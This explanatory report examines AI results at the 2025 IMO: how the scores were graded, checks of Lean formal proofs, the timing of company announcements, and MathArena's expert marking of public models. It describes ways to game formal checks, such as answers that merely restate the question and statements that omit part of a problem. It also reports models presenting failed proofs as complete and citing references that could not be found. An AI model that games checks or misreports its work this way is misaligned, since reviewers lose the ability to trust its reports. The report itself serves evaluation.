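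The answer changes at λ = 1/√2, and Bazza wins below that value. When Alice chooses a, he chooses b so that a² + b² = 2, which uses up his allowance exactly. Since (a + b)² is at least a² + b², each pair of turns adds at least √2 to the sum. After k pairs the sum is at least k√2, while Alice's limit on her next turn is λ(2k + 1). When λ is less than 1/√2, the sum eventually exceeds the limit and she cannot move.

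When λ is above 1/√2, Alice wins by choosing 0 on every turn until she can choose a number large enough to end the game. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Bazza's numbers add up to at most k√2 after k of his turns. Alice's limit on the sum grows faster than that, so the largest number she can choose grows roughly in proportion to k. Bazza's limit on the sum of squares also grows in proportion to k, so the largest single number it allows grows only like √k. Eventually Alice can choose a number whose square exceeds Bazza's limit, leaving him with no legal move. When λ is exactly 1/√2, the same two strategies let each player keep playing for ever.

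A strict marker could take a point off a solution like this in a few places. For example, Bazza's strategy works only if a is at most √2, because otherwise there is no suitable b. This condition always holds, since Alice's limit never allows her more than 1/√2, but a solution has to show it. Whether a marker would deduct a point for leaving it out depends on the marking scheme.

Coordinators who agree that an answer contains both strategies might argue over whether it deserves 6 or 7, but they would not give it 0. To give 0, the coordinator must have thought the answer had no working strategy or been unable to find one. If the answer came from one of the two companies with 35 points, that company's total would fall to 28. The reader who compared the two sets of proofs also went through both companies' answers to Problem 5 and expected full marks for each, which makes it less likely, though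 still possible, that the coordinator meant one of them.

### What the IMO has left unsaid

Dolinar's statements do not answer the graders' objections. The Sizzle, an Australian technology newsletter, asked the contest's host, the Australian Maths Trust, about OpenAI's announcement. The trust pointed to Dolinar's statement that the IMO could not validate the companies' methods. That was a fair answer about OpenAI, but it has no bearing on how the IMO came to confirm DeepMind's score.

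Neither Dolinar's confirmation nor DeepMind's announcement names the people who read the five proofs or the official who approved the total. Neither gives a date for the marking, which could have happened any time up to the Monday, or says whether the graders had the confidential marking schemes. "The same criteria" might mean those schemes, or only the usual scale from 0 to 7 and a coordinator's sense of what deserves a 7.

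OpenAI disclosed more about its grading, which required all three panel members to agree. DeepMind had more independent confirmation from the IMO president, who had no AI model to promote, but it did not say how many graders read each proof or how they handled disagreements.

If a coordinator for each of the five problems read DeepMind's answer against the marking scheme and checked any doubts with the problem captain, the 35 points are very nearly equivalent to 35 points awarded to a student. If a few graders looked over the proofs as a favour and found nothing wrong, the IMO's confirmation is good evidence that the mathematics is correct, but the score is only about as well supported as OpenAI's. A list of who marked which problem, and when, would be enough to show which of these happened.

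## ByteDance's and Harmonic's results, checked by computer

The Chinese technology company ByteDance and the AI start-up Harmonic built systems that write most of their proofs in Lean, the language AlphaProof used in 2024. A program checks these proofs, but people still have to check that each problem was translated correctly into Lean.

### How Lean checks a proof

A person first translates the problem into a theorem in Lean, with the keyword "sorry" marking where the proof should go. The AI system replaces "sorry" with code. Lean's kernel, a small core program, then checks that every step follows from the definitions, earlier results and three standard axioms. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof.

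Both systems also use Lean while they search. ByteDance's Seed Prover writes a whole proof and revises it in response to Lean's error messages. Harmonic's system, Aristotle, builds a proof one step at a time (Achim et al., *Aristotle*, 2025). When it has a proof, it writes everything to one self-contained file and runs Lean again to check for kernel errors and list the axioms used.

Computer checking catches mistakes like one in Aristotle's work on Problem 4, which is about a sequence of positive integers. In an early prose draft, Aristotle wrote that after one decrease the sequence becomes strictly decreasing, and therefore eventually constant. A strictly decreasing sequence is never constant, but a tired marker could easily miss the error. Aristotle fixed the argument while turning it into code.

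ByteDance's proof of Problem 3 is 2,000 lines long, but a reader who trusts Lean needs to check only the few lines that state the theorem.

### Translating Problem 3

Joseph Myers, who had proposed a protocol for marking prose proofs, also published rules for translating problems in *IMO Lean formalization conventions*. Under his rules, a problem that asks for a value has two gaps, one for the answer and one for the proof. In simplified form, Problem 3 could look like this:

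```
def answer : ℝ := sorry

theorem result :
    IsLeast {c | ∀ f, Bonza f → ∀ n, f n ≤ c * n} answer := by
  sorry
```

The set contains every constant c for which f(n) ≤ cn holds for all bonza functions f and all positive integers n. "IsLeast" means that the answer is the smallest member of this set. With 4 as the answer, the solver has to prove both that 4 is in the set and that no smaller number is.

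The translator also has to supply the definition of "bonza", which requires f(a) to divide bᵃ − f(b)ᶠ⁽ᵃ⁾. The definition will be wrong if the translator does this subtraction in Lean's natural numbers, where subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives 0. Every positive integer divides 0, so the condition would hold automatically whenever f(b)ᶠ⁽ᵃ⁾ is at least as large as bᵃ. The function f(n) = n² would then count as bonza, because f(b)ᶠ⁽ᵃ⁾ is b to the power 2a². But n² outgrows every constant multiple of n, so no constant c would work and the theorem would be false. The translator can avoid this by subtracting in the integers, or by writing the condition as a congruence, as Achim and colleagues do in their paper.

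According to Myers, an AI system attempting a 2001 IMO problem once ran into a faulty translation with this kind of subtraction. Aristotle also found four false exercises in the Lean version of a textbook by the mathematician Terence Tao. One stated a strict inequality that fails at a single point, where both sides are 0.

People usually notice a translation error that makes a theorem false, because the system cannot prove it. A translation that leaves out part of the problem is more dangerous. If the translator of Problem 3 wrote only that f(n) ≤ 4n for every bonza function, the solver would not have to construct a function that reaches 4n, and Lean would accept a proof that solved only part of the problem. Myers warns that some benchmark problems have included only one direction of an "if and only if".

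### When the answer repeats the question

Every 2025 problem except the geometry problem asked contestants to find an answer. If the answer is left blank, a system can fill the blank with a description of what the question asks for.

Myers illustrates this with the made-up problem of finding all natural numbers n for which aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has a solution in positive integers a, b and c. The intended answer is {1, 2}, and proving it requires Fermat's Last Theorem. But a solver could define the answer as "the set of all n for which such a, b and c exist". The statement to prove is then that this set equals itself, and Lean accepts a one-word proof.

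The trick saves less work on Problem 3. A solver could define the answer as the greatest lower bound of the set of constants that work. It would still have to prove that some constant works, since otherwise there would be no smallest one, but a crude bound such as f(n) ≤ 100n would be enough. A short general argument then shows that the greatest lower bound also works. The solver would need much of the usual upper-bound argument, but could omit the number 4 and the construction that rules out anything smaller. Lean would accept this too, but a coordinator would not, because the answer only restates the question.

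No general test can distinguish a real answer from a restatement of the problem, so Myers requires a person to inspect the answer. ByteDance and Harmonic avoided this difficulty by putting a proposed answer into the theorem before their provers started. *Seed-Prover* (Luoxin Chen, Jinming Gu, Liankai Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that another ByteDance model, Seed1.6-Thinking, proposed the answers and that human experts then translated the problems. Harmonic used a language model that could run simple mathematical programs to propose its answers.

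Myers calls this "easy mode", because the prover knows what it has to prove. A wrong answer could not have passed the check, since a correctly translated theorem containing it would be false. But neither company's paper gives the number of answers the model proposed or explains how the company chose among them. If people picked the right answer from a list, the model had human help. In *IMO 2025 problem statements*, a thread that Myers (2025) opened on the Lean forum, Jason Rute recalled that AlphaProof had chosen answers automatically in 2024 by trying to prove or disprove every candidate, which soon eliminated the wrong ones.

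### ByteDance's 30 points

The IMO invited ByteDance to take part and set 18 July as the deadline for proofs. On 23 July, ByteDance Seed (2025), the company's AI research team, announced an "IMO-certified" score of 30, a silver-level result. Its Seed Prover system had proved four problems by the deadline and proved Problem 1 afterwards.

| Problem | Search time | Length of Lean proof | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
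| 1 | Four more days after the contest | 4,000 lines | 2 |
| 2 | 2 seconds | Solved outside Lean | 7 |
| 3 | Three days | 2,000 lines | 7 |
| 4 | Three days | 4,000 lines | 7 |
| 5 | One day | Not stated | 7 |
| 6 | No proof | None | 0 |

Most of these searches ran far longer than the students' exam, so the scores were not achieved under exam conditions. Much of the time went into a broad search. On the hardest problems, Seed Prover started with thousands of conjectures, for instance that an unknown function never takes the same value twice. It tried to prove or disprove each one and kept those it proved as lemmas. After several days, it used a few hundred of the most promising lemmas to attempt the main theorem.

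*Seed-Prover* says in its abstract that the team took part in the IMO and fully proved five of the six problems. Its results table shows that the team proved four during the contest and the fifth in a later attempt. The score of 30 is for the contest result, not the later total of five.

*Seed Prover 1.5* (2025), published that December, reported that a new version of ByteDance's system had proved the same five problems within 16.5 hours, considerably faster than before. Solutions to all five had been public for months by then.

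### How a formal attempt earned 2 out of 7

Lean either accepts or rejects a proof of the whole theorem, so the 2 points for Problem 1 could not have come from Lean. According to ByteDance Seed, the system had found only the "correct construction" for this problem by the deadline, presumably sets of lines showing that 0, 1 and 3 sunny lines are possible. It had not proved that every other number is impossible.

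Someone must have decided that this unfinished work deserved 2 points, because even if Lean had checked the construction, it could not have determined how many points the marking scheme gave for it. The score is weak evidence that someone who knew the scheme looked at ByteDance's work, since an outsider would have had little reason to choose 2 over 1 or 3.

ByteDance Seed wrote that it had confirmed the score with "the IMO Committee" before publishing it. In a PDF version of the announcement, ByteDance Seed (2025) also thanked the committee for "help with grading". It did not name the markers or say whether they read the Lean code or the prose translations published with it. It also did not include a statement from an IMO official, whereas DeepMind had included one from Dolinar.

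This hardly matters for Problems 3, 4 and 5, because anyone can run Lean on the proofs and compare the theorem statements with the exam paper. But the 2 points on Problem 1 depend entirely on the marking that ByteDance says the IMO confirmed. Any confirmation would have covered only the work itself, because Dolinar had said that the IMO could not validate companies' methods.

### Harmonic's five proofs

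Harmonic waited until 28 July to announce that Aristotle had solved Problems 1 to 5. *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad* says the proofs "did not require human checking" because a computer had verified them. Harmonic published the proofs on GitHub, so others could test the claim.

Alex Meiburg (2025), a contributor to Aristotle, opened the thread *Harmonic* on the Lean forum, where members examined Harmonic's solution files. Martin Dvořák reported that all the files ran successfully on his computer. Bhavik Mehta noticed that the project's standard build command did not check any of the solutions, and that the theorems in the solution files did not match those in Harmonic's separate problem statement files. He did not say whether the differences affected the mathematics.

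The proofs of Problems 3 and 4 also used a command called native_decide. It runs a calculation as an ordinary compiled program and accepts the result, so the reader has to trust Lean's compiler as well as its much smaller kernel. Using the command adds an axiom to Lean's standard three. Niels Voss argued that when someone might be trying to cheat, a proof with this axiom deserves no more trust than one with a gap.

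Kim Morrison therefore went through the calculations by hand and thought they were correct. The only calculation in Problem 3 checks that 8 is 2 to the power 3. Two others worried Morrison more because they relied on default values and triggered an internal error when run separately. Myers and Mehta traced this partly to Harmonic's translation of Problem 4, which picked numbers from a list using a function that returns a default value when the list has no entry at the given position. Myers's conventions now advise against such functions.

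Tudor Achim, Harmonic's chief executive, replied that the company rarely found errors with native_decide and could turn it off with little loss of performance. Myers argued that a proof someone has to review by hand counts as an informal solution, even if it is sound. By that standard, Harmonic's claim about human checking was wrong for Problems 3 and 4, although nobody in the thread found a false step.

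Lean has limited support for olympiad geometry, so both companies used specialised geometry programs for Problem 2. Myers also counts solutions as informal if they rely on a diagram to settle how the points are arranged, as some geometry programs do. ByteDance published computer-checked proofs of the same five problems as Harmonic, five days before Harmonic's announcement. But The Decoder's *AI startup tackles bottleneck where people spend more time checking AI content* (2025) repeated Harmonic's claim that Aristotle was the first AI system to verify all its solutions formally.

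Harmonic has disclosed less than ByteDance about how long its system took. *Aristotle* describes a model with more than 200 billion parameters, many copies working in parallel, and retraining on the system's own attempts at a problem, but gives no running times for the IMO problems. The mathematician Emily Riehl asked in Meiburg's thread how long the whole process had taken and whether the separate model had written the full statements or only the answers, but nobody from Harmonic replied there.

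### Myers's shared statements

Before the contest, Myers had tried to make formal results comparable. In January 2025, his *Suggested formalization conventions* proposed that all entrants in a given year use the same Lean version of the problems. He posted his own translations on 16 July and wrote that companies reporting formal results without a common version would have "earned criticism for evading comparability".

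ByteDance and Harmonic both wrote their own Lean statements of the problems. When Myers asked Harmonic why, Achim said there had been no official AI competition and so no official Lean statements. Myers replied that he believed the IMO had been ready to provide them. The chief coordinator had asked him about them at the start of the event, a few days before the organisers concluded that all the AI companies wanted the problems only in English.

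Separate formal translations of a problem are legitimate if each matches the exam paper, but they can differ in difficulty. Myers stated Problem 1 with actual lines in the Euclidean plane. Ralph Furman wondered whether a version with whole numbers or finitely many objects would be easier for a system to prove. Because the two companies did not use a common statement, ByteDance's four extra days on Problem 1 do not show how hard Harmonic's version would have been.

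## When companies were asked to announce, and when they did

Harmonic announced its result on 28 July, the date the IMO Board had requested. OpenAI had announced on 19 July, the evening of the closing ceremony, and DeepMind on 21 July. Critics accused OpenAI of breaking an embargo and upstaging the ceremony. They were mostly concerned about courtesy to the students, but the timing also affected the marking, because it gave OpenAI's rivals a reason to get their scores confirmed quickly.

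### The dates

The host's website, the Australian Maths Trust's *International Mathematical Olympiad 2025*, gives the dates of the contest but no clock times for the last day. The programme for a gathering of former contestants, *2025 International Mathematical Olympiad Alumni Reunion*, lists some, marked as approximate. The Sunshine Coast, where the contest took place, is ten hours ahead of universal time (UTC). A dash in the table means that only a date is known.

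| Sunshine Coast time | UTC | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 15 and 16 July | – | Students sit the two papers |
| 17 and 18 July | – | Coordinators and leaders agree the marks |
| 18 July, night | 18 July | The Jury decides the medals |
| 19 July, 16:00 | 19 July, 06:00 | Closing ceremony due to start |
| 19 July, 17:50 | 19 July, 07:50 | OpenAI announces its result |
| 19 July, 18:00 | 19 July, 08:00 | Closing party due to start |
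| 22 July, morning | 21 July | DeepMind announces its result |
| 23 July (company's date) | – | ByteDance announces its result |
| 28 July (company's date) | – | Harmonic announces its result |

The ID number of Alexander Wei's first post on X, 1946477742855532918, shows when OpenAI made its announcement, because X builds these numbers partly from the time of posting. Dividing the ID by 2²² and dropping the remainder gives 464,076,457,704, the number of milliseconds between a starting point in November 2010 and the post. Adding the 1,288,834,974,657 milliseconds between the beginning of 1970 and that starting point gives 1,752,911,432,361 milliseconds since 1970 began, or 07:50:32 UTC on 19 July 2025. That was 17:50:32 on the Sunshine Coast and 00:50:32 in California.

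Noam Brown gave a similar time in a post that Willison quotes. He wrote that OpenAI had announced at about 1 a.m. in California, or 6 p.m. in Queensland, "after the award ceremony concluded".

Wei therefore posted an hour and fifty minutes after the ceremony was due to start. Seyoon Ragavan, the grader who objected to DeepMind's phrase "officially graded", wrote in *IMO 2025* that an AI company had made its announcement within an hour of the students receiving their medals. He had no wish to make the company look good, so his account is strong evidence that the students already had their medals when Wei posted. It is less clear that the ceremony had finished, because the reunion's programme has no end time for it and there could have been speeches after the medals. But a party was due to start ten minutes later, so Brown was probably right that the ceremony was over.

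### How "party" became "ceremony"

The claim that OpenAI announced before the closing ceremony seems to have started as a remark about the closing party. Joseph Myers wrote in the thread Jiang had opened that he had talked at the party with Ria van Huffel, the IMO's secretary general. Van Huffel was happy for him to say that the Jury and the coordinators generally thought it "rude and inappropriate" for AI developers to announce results too close to the IMO. Myers gave "before the closing party, in this case" as an example of too close, which fits the time of Wei's post.

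Mikhail Samin, who runs an AI governance non-profit, then wrote on X that OpenAI had announced before the closing ceremony. He used Myers's words "rude and inappropriate" and posted a screenshot of Myers's message. He may have misread "party" as "ceremony", or got the timing from a friend he credited with other parts of the story.

By the time Edwards (2025) covered the dispute for the technology site Ars Technica, in *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*, the claim was attributed to a more authoritative source. He wrote that an IMO coordinator had told Samin that OpenAI announced before the ceremony, "contradicting Brown's claim". However, Myers had not contradicted Brown. Both could be right if Wei posted between the ceremony and the party.

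Mashable (2025) was more cautious and called Samin's account hearsay. It had asked Myers about the screenshot but had no confirmation that it was genuine. Myers's message is in the Lean forum's public archive, where anyone can compare its wording with the screenshot.

### What the IMO asked, and whom

Press reports also ran together several requests for delay. The people involved described them like this:

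| Speaker | Who wanted a delay, and from whom | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Myers, after speaking to van Huffel | Coordinators, from AI developers in general | At least a week after the closing ceremony |
| Harmonic, on 20 July | The IMO Board, from the companies that took part | 28 July |
| Samin, in a later post | IMO representatives and cooperating companies, by agreement on 16 July | 28 July or later |
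| Hassabis, on 21 July | The IMO Board, from "all AI labs" | After experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim |
| Brown | One organiser or Board member, from OpenAI | After the ceremony |

The one-week wait the coordinators favored would have ended on 26 July. Myers described their opinion after OpenAI had already announced its result. He said that he could not speak for the Board or the IMO, and that he had not had a chance to discuss the matter with Dolinar. Nothing in his message suggests that anyone had sent the coordinators' opinion to the companies. Mashable nevertheless reported, citing Samin, that the IMO had asked the companies working with it to wait a week.

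The Board's request is better documented. Edwards quotes a post by Harmonic saying that the Board had asked it and "the other leading AI companies that participated" to hold their results until 28 July. A Reuters report carried by GDN Online gave the same date for the companies whose results the IMO had certified. Samin's later account, reproduced in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, adds that the date came out of the meetings on 16 July. Harmonic is the best source of the three because it had received the request itself and was complying with it.

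It is less clear whether the request covered OpenAI. Hassabis's phrase "all AI labs" would include it, but Harmonic and Reuters both referred only to companies that took part. OpenAI had turned down the Lean version of the event and, according to Samin, was not at the meetings. Edwards wrote that OpenAI "appears to have violated the embargo agreement", but OpenAI could not have violated an agreement it never made. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* concludes that OpenAI broke neither an agreement nor its word, but still criticises it for failing to honour the competition.

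### Brown's conversation

OpenAI's defence depends on one conversation, which its staff described in slightly different ways. In the post that Edwards quotes, Brown wrote that OpenAI had not been in touch with the IMO, but that he had told one organiser about the announcement beforehand, who asked him to wait until after the closing ceremony out of respect for the students. In the post that Willison quotes, Brown called the person "an IMO board member" and added that nobody had asked OpenAI to wait longer. OpenAI then told Reuters that it had a board member's permission to publish after the ceremony.

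These versions could all describe the same conversation, since a Board member might also be an organiser, but each makes OpenAI's position sound a little more official. Someone who asks a company to wait until after the ceremony may only be trying to prevent the worst outcome, particularly if the company has called "to let him know" what it is about to do. That is different from giving permission on the Board's behalf. Brown's statement that OpenAI was not in touch with the IMO also needs qualifying, because by his own account the IMO had emailed the company about the Lean event two months earlier.

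Brown did not name the person, so outsiders cannot ask him whether he knew about the 28 July date. If he knew but did not mention it, OpenAI had good reason to think it had done what the IMO wanted. One commenter quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* argued that OpenAI could have learned the coordinators' view by talking to the right people, as other companies apparently had. That criticism is fair, but it is a charge of carelessness rather than dishonesty.

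### Why DeepMind could publish on 21 July

DeepMind also published before 28 July, but with the IMO's consent. Hassabis wrote that DeepMind had "now been given permission", and Dolinar told Reuters that the competition had allowed the cooperating companies to publish on Monday 21 July. DeepMind's announcement appeared when it was already Tuesday morning in Australia.

Some later accounts omit the change of date. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* describes the cooperating companies as agreeing to wait until "the following Monday", 21 July, although it also reproduces Samin's statement that they had agreed to wait until 28 July. Hassabis's reference to the Board's "original request" makes more sense if the Board first asked for 28 July and then relented.

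Edwards wrote that OpenAI's announcement had prompted DeepMind to bring its own forward. Reuters did not report why Dolinar allowed this. The most likely reason is that after OpenAI's post the delay no longer protected the students from AI headlines and only penalised the companies that had cooperated. ByteDance published two days after DeepMind. Harmonic kept to 28 July, announcing its result in a livestream that also launched a test version of its app (Harmonic, 2025).

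### How the hurry affected the marking

With a release date of 28 July, companies would have had nine days after the ceremony to get their proofs marked. The coordinators were busy with students' scripts on 17 and 18 July, and the host's programme scheduled everyone to leave on 20 July. In the following week, people who had worked on those problems could have carefully marked five AI proofs by email. Instead, DeepMind's score and Dolinar's confirmation of it were public about two days after OpenAI's post, while many of the people who could have checked the proofs were travelling.

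According to Ragavan, OpenAI's early announcement led a company to bring laptops to the closing dinner and ask graders for instant marking. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* also gives haste as the likely reason. The timing fits, since the party was due to start just after Wei posted. But it was also the last evening the graders would all be together, so a company might have brought its laptops anyway. The link to the announcement is plausible, but neither grader reports hearing it from the company.

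Hassabis wrote that companies were to wait until independent experts had verified "the official results", which could mean the companies' results or the students'. If he meant the companies', the Board wanted the marking finished before anyone announced a score, and OpenAI's post disrupted that plan. If he meant the students', the delay was only a courtesy. The Jury decided the medals on the night of 18 July, so verification of the students' results was complete before the ceremony and cannot explain a wait until 28 July.

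He also wrote that DeepMind "didn't announce on Friday", but the remark is too vague to establish when DeepMind's solutions were marked. It might mean that DeepMind already had a confirmed score on Friday 18 July, in which case it did not need to hurry the graders. But Wei posted less than an hour after midnight on Saturday in California, and Hassabis may have been thinking of that as Friday night.

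An early announcement also makes it harder for outsiders to check a claim. Just over two weeks before the first exam, Myers had warned in Jiang's thread that companies might rush to announce while many of the people able to comment were still busy at the IMO or out of contact on the way home. Wei posted just as those people were heading to dinner. The coordinators, who knew best what a strict marker would deduct, therefore could not easily respond while the first news stories were appearing.

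This was a temporary problem for OpenAI's proofs, because they stayed online for anyone to read later. The marking was harder to examine. Two days after the announcement, Edwards wrote that OpenAI planned to publish its grading rubrics as well as the proofs, and that the panel had reportedly marked the proofs blind. If OpenAI had waited and released the rubrics with the score, readers could have judged from the start how strictly its three medallists had marked.

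### The students' recognition

Ragavan thought the students deserved the "sole limelight for much longer than one hour". He complained that most coverage of the IMO after the ceremony was about AI, and thought the students would probably have had that attention otherwise. Myers was angrier, and saw the announcement as typical of AI companies that take what they want without regard for others. As another example from the same week, he said that automated programs collecting data for AI companies had apparently overloaded the system coordinators used to enter scores, and the organisers had to take down the public live scoreboard. He did not name the companies.

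Dolinar was more positive and thought the publicity had helped the IMO, according to El País. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* similarly suggests that the row may have drawn more attention to the students.

The disagreement depends on what newspapers would have printed without the AI results, which nobody can observe. Many would probably have printed nothing, because a school mathematics contest is rarely international news. Coverage of national teams also continued. VOV reported on Vietnam's medals, and Free Malaysia Today ran a headline about the humans beating the AI models. So Ragavan was probably too pessimistic in assuming that the AI stories displaced stories about students. But he was right about what the AI stories contained. The Reuters report gave one sentence to the 630 contestants' results and got the number of gold medals wrong.

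Dolinar ended his closing-day statement by hoping the students would "enjoy your day in the spotlight". The Sizzle's *World student math competition disses OpenAI over AI claims* (2025) took this as a hint about the companies' announcements. Dolinar wrote the statement before OpenAI's announcement, since it refers to an event "later this morning" and Wei did not post until the evening. So neither that remark nor his warning in the same statement that the IMO could not validate companies' methods can have been a response to OpenAI's post.

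Oliver Nash, who worked on DeepMind's 2024 entry, recalled in Jiang's other thread that the team had agreed to share nothing until the competition was over. He thought a children's event should have time to celebrate the children "before advertising corporate interests". OpenAI literally met that condition in 2025, if Brown is right that the ceremony had finished, but its announcement came about ten minutes before the students' party.

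## Publicly available models at the 2025 USAMO and IMO, marked by experts

When OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced their scores of 35, nobody outside the two companies could run the models that had earned them, but researchers could run models that AI companies had already released. MathArena, a project of ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT, gave such models the problems from the 2025 USAMO and IMO and had experts mark the proofs. The experts did not have the official marking schemes, but MathArena published the proofs with the experts' comments. The best model publicly available at the time of the IMO scored about 13 points on the IMO problems.

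### Marking the 2025 USAMO

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) has the same format as the IMO. The MathArena team gave the March 2025 problems to models within hours of their release (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025, *Proof or Bluff?*). Each model produced 24 proofs, four for each problem. The team warned the models in the prompt that human judges would grade their answers, that skipping important steps would lower the grade and that stating the result alone would not be enough.

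Four people marked the proofs. Each had competed for a national team at the IMO or reached the final stage of selection for one. Before marking, they practised on three problems from the 2024 USAMO and cleared up small misunderstandings. Each then marked the proofs for three of the 2025 problems, so every proof received two independent marks. MathArena averaged the two, whereas IMO coordinators and leaders have to agree on a single score.

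The USAMO does not publish its marking schemes, so the graders wrote their own. They collected solutions, mainly from olympiad discussions on the Art of Problem Solving forums, and checked that they were correct. They then divided each problem's 7 points among the main steps of the solution.

In Problem 1, for instance, contestants had to prove that, for fixed positive integers k and d, every digit of nᵏ in base 2n is greater than d when n is odd and large enough. The scheme gives 1 point for a formula for the digits, 3 for rewriting it in a form that is easy to bound, 2 for the bound and 1 for choosing how large n must be. A script loses the last point if it does not prove that nᵏ has at most k digits. That proof takes one line, because nᵏ is smaller than (2n)ᵏ, and another panel might have let a student treat it as obvious. But a reader who thinks the deduction too harsh can find the rule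 and dispute it. OpenAI announced its score without a scheme that readers could check this way.

The graders received the first proofs as anonymous PDFs, without the models' reasoning. Proofs from the five models that MathArena tested later were not fully anonymous. Those five include the four with the highest scores, so knowing which model wrote a proof could have influenced the marks. This is unlikely to explain much of the difference in scores, because three of the four averaged more than 6 out of 7 on Problem 1, where no earlier model had averaged more than 1.5.

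### The first scores and the revisions

The first version of the study appeared on 27 March 2025 and covered six models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. Marcus wrote at the time that none had scored above 5%. By 30 April, Petrov and colleagues had revised the abstract to report 25% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and less than 5% for every other model. The latest version, which they presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, covers eleven models, the best of which scored 30%.

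The scores below come from the latest version and are averages over four attempts and two graders.

| Model | Where it first appears | Problem 1 | Problem 4 | Total out of 42 | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | First version | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | First version | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | First version | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
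| QwQ-32B | First version | 1.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| o1-pro | First version | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| o3-mini | First version | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | April revision | 6.5 | 3.5 | 10.3 | 24.5 |
| Grok 3 | A later version | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| o4-mini | A later version | 6.3 | 1.8 | 8.0 | 19.0 |
| o3 | A later version | 4.0 | 4.4 | 9.1 | 21.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | A later version | 7.0 | 5.3 | 12.6 | 30.0 |

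The first six models wrote 144 proofs in total, and none earned full marks. Among the seven models that scored below 5%, the only proof to earn the full 7 points was one of Grok 3's attempts at Problem 1.

Most of the points came from Problems 1 and 4, the two easiest. Nine of the 44 attempts at Problem 4, a geometry problem, were correct. All nine used algebra without any geometric insight, much as OpenAI's model did on Problem 2 at the IMO.

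The later scores are less reliable as tests on unseen problems. o3, o4-mini and the May version of DeepSeek-R1 came out after the USAMO problems were public, so their training could have included solutions. The team has given conflicting accounts of whether Gemini 2.5 Pro came out before the problems were public. Petrov and colleagues say it did, but *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later MathArena paper, puts the best score by a model released before the contest at just under 5%, which would exclude Gemini. The version tested has the date 25 March in its name. Even if it came out shortly after the contest, Google would have had very little time to train it on the solutions.

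### How the proofs failed

For each failed proof, the graders recorded the first step that was wrong or inadequately explained. They sorted these errors into four types:

- **Logic:** a step does not follow from what comes before it. This was the most common type.
- **Assumption:** the proof relies on something unproved or false. On Problem 4, o3-mini took for granted that a point lay outside a circle, which was wrong.
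- **Creativity:** the whole strategy is mistaken. Problem 3 describes a game between Alice and Bob, and most models argued that Bob wins, although Alice has a winning strategy.
- **Algebra or arithmetic:** a calculation goes wrong and the proof depends on it.

The arithmetic errors were the easiest to check. Problem 5 asks which positive integers k make the sum of the kth powers of the binomial coefficients C(n, 0), C(n, 1), …, C(n, n) divisible by n + 1 for every positive integer n. The answer is all even k. Odd values of k fail at n = 2, where the sum, 2 + 2ᵏ, is not a multiple of 3.

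The original DeepSeek-R1 tried k = 4 with n = 7, got a total of 1,894,391 and rejected k = 4 because 8 does not divide that number. The correct total is 3,395,016, which is 8 times 424,377. A grader could have spotted the mistake without redoing the sum, because the binomial coefficients for n = 7 come in equal pairs and so the total must be even.

A logical gap can be harder to see, as in an attempt at Problem 2 by Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The problem concerns a polynomial P(x) of degree n with real coefficients, a nonzero constant term and no repeated roots. For some k smaller than n, every polynomial of degree k that divides P(x) has at least one coefficient equal to zero. Contestants had to prove that P(x) has a root that is not real.

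A natural approach is to suppose that all the roots are real and look for a contradiction. Any k of the roots give a divisor of degree k, so it is enough to find k roots whose divisor has no zero coefficients. The model chose specific roots for P(x), the integers from 1 to n, and took the divisor with roots 1 to k. Since these roots are all positive, the divisor's coefficients alternate in sign and none is zero. With k = 2, for example, the divisor is (x − 1)(x − 2) = x² − 3x + 2. The model declared a contradiction and concluded that P(x) must have a nonreal root.

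The model had dealt only with the polynomial it had chosen. The problem covers every possible P(x), and when some roots are positive and others negative, terms can cancel. For example, the roots 1 and −1 give x² − 1, which has no x term. A valid proof must show that some choice of k roots always avoids such cancellation, which is the main difficulty of the problem. The model's calculations were correct and its last lines had the usual form of a proof by contradiction, so a hurried reader could easily have accepted the proof. The graders gave 0 to all four of this model's attempts. Claude 3.7 made a similar leap on the same problem when it proved something about one coefficient and then applied it to all of them.

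### Failed proofs that claimed to be complete

Petrov and colleagues found that the models almost always claimed to have solved the problem. The two exceptions were attempts at Problem 2 in which o3 wrote that it could not give a rigorous solution. Students, by contrast, generally know when they have not solved a problem. Marcus thought the models' overconfidence mattered more than their low scores, since many professional mathematicians would also struggle with the problems.

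o3-mini often left gaps in its proofs by calling a step "trivial" when the rest of the proof depended on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro invented references, and in all four attempts at Problem 6 it cited works that the graders could not find. QwQ found that all even k work in Problem 5, but gave 2 as its final answer because it assumed the answer had to be a single boxed number. Petrov and colleagues blame this habit on training that rewards models for clearly marked final answers.

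A confident conclusion was therefore no evidence that a proof was correct, so someone had to read the whole proof. The team also tried using models as graders but considered none reliable enough to replace people.

OpenAI's model may have been better at recognising failure. According to Epoch AI, an OpenAI researcher said the model knew it did not have the right answer to Problem 6 at the IMO. The claim is plausible because OpenAI submitted no proof for that problem, but nobody outside the company has confirmed it.

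### Marking public models on the 2025 IMO problems

The MathArena team repeated the exercise in July. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) describes much the same marking procedure. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each problem that was meant to resemble the official one, including points for partial progress. Two judges then marked each anonymised proof independently and gave reasons for their marks.

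This time, each model wrote 32 proofs and chose the best in a knockout tournament, comparing them in pairs until one was left after 31 comparisons. Only that proof went to the judges. The team repeated this four times for each of the six problems, so each model wrote 768 proofs and the judges marked 24 of them.

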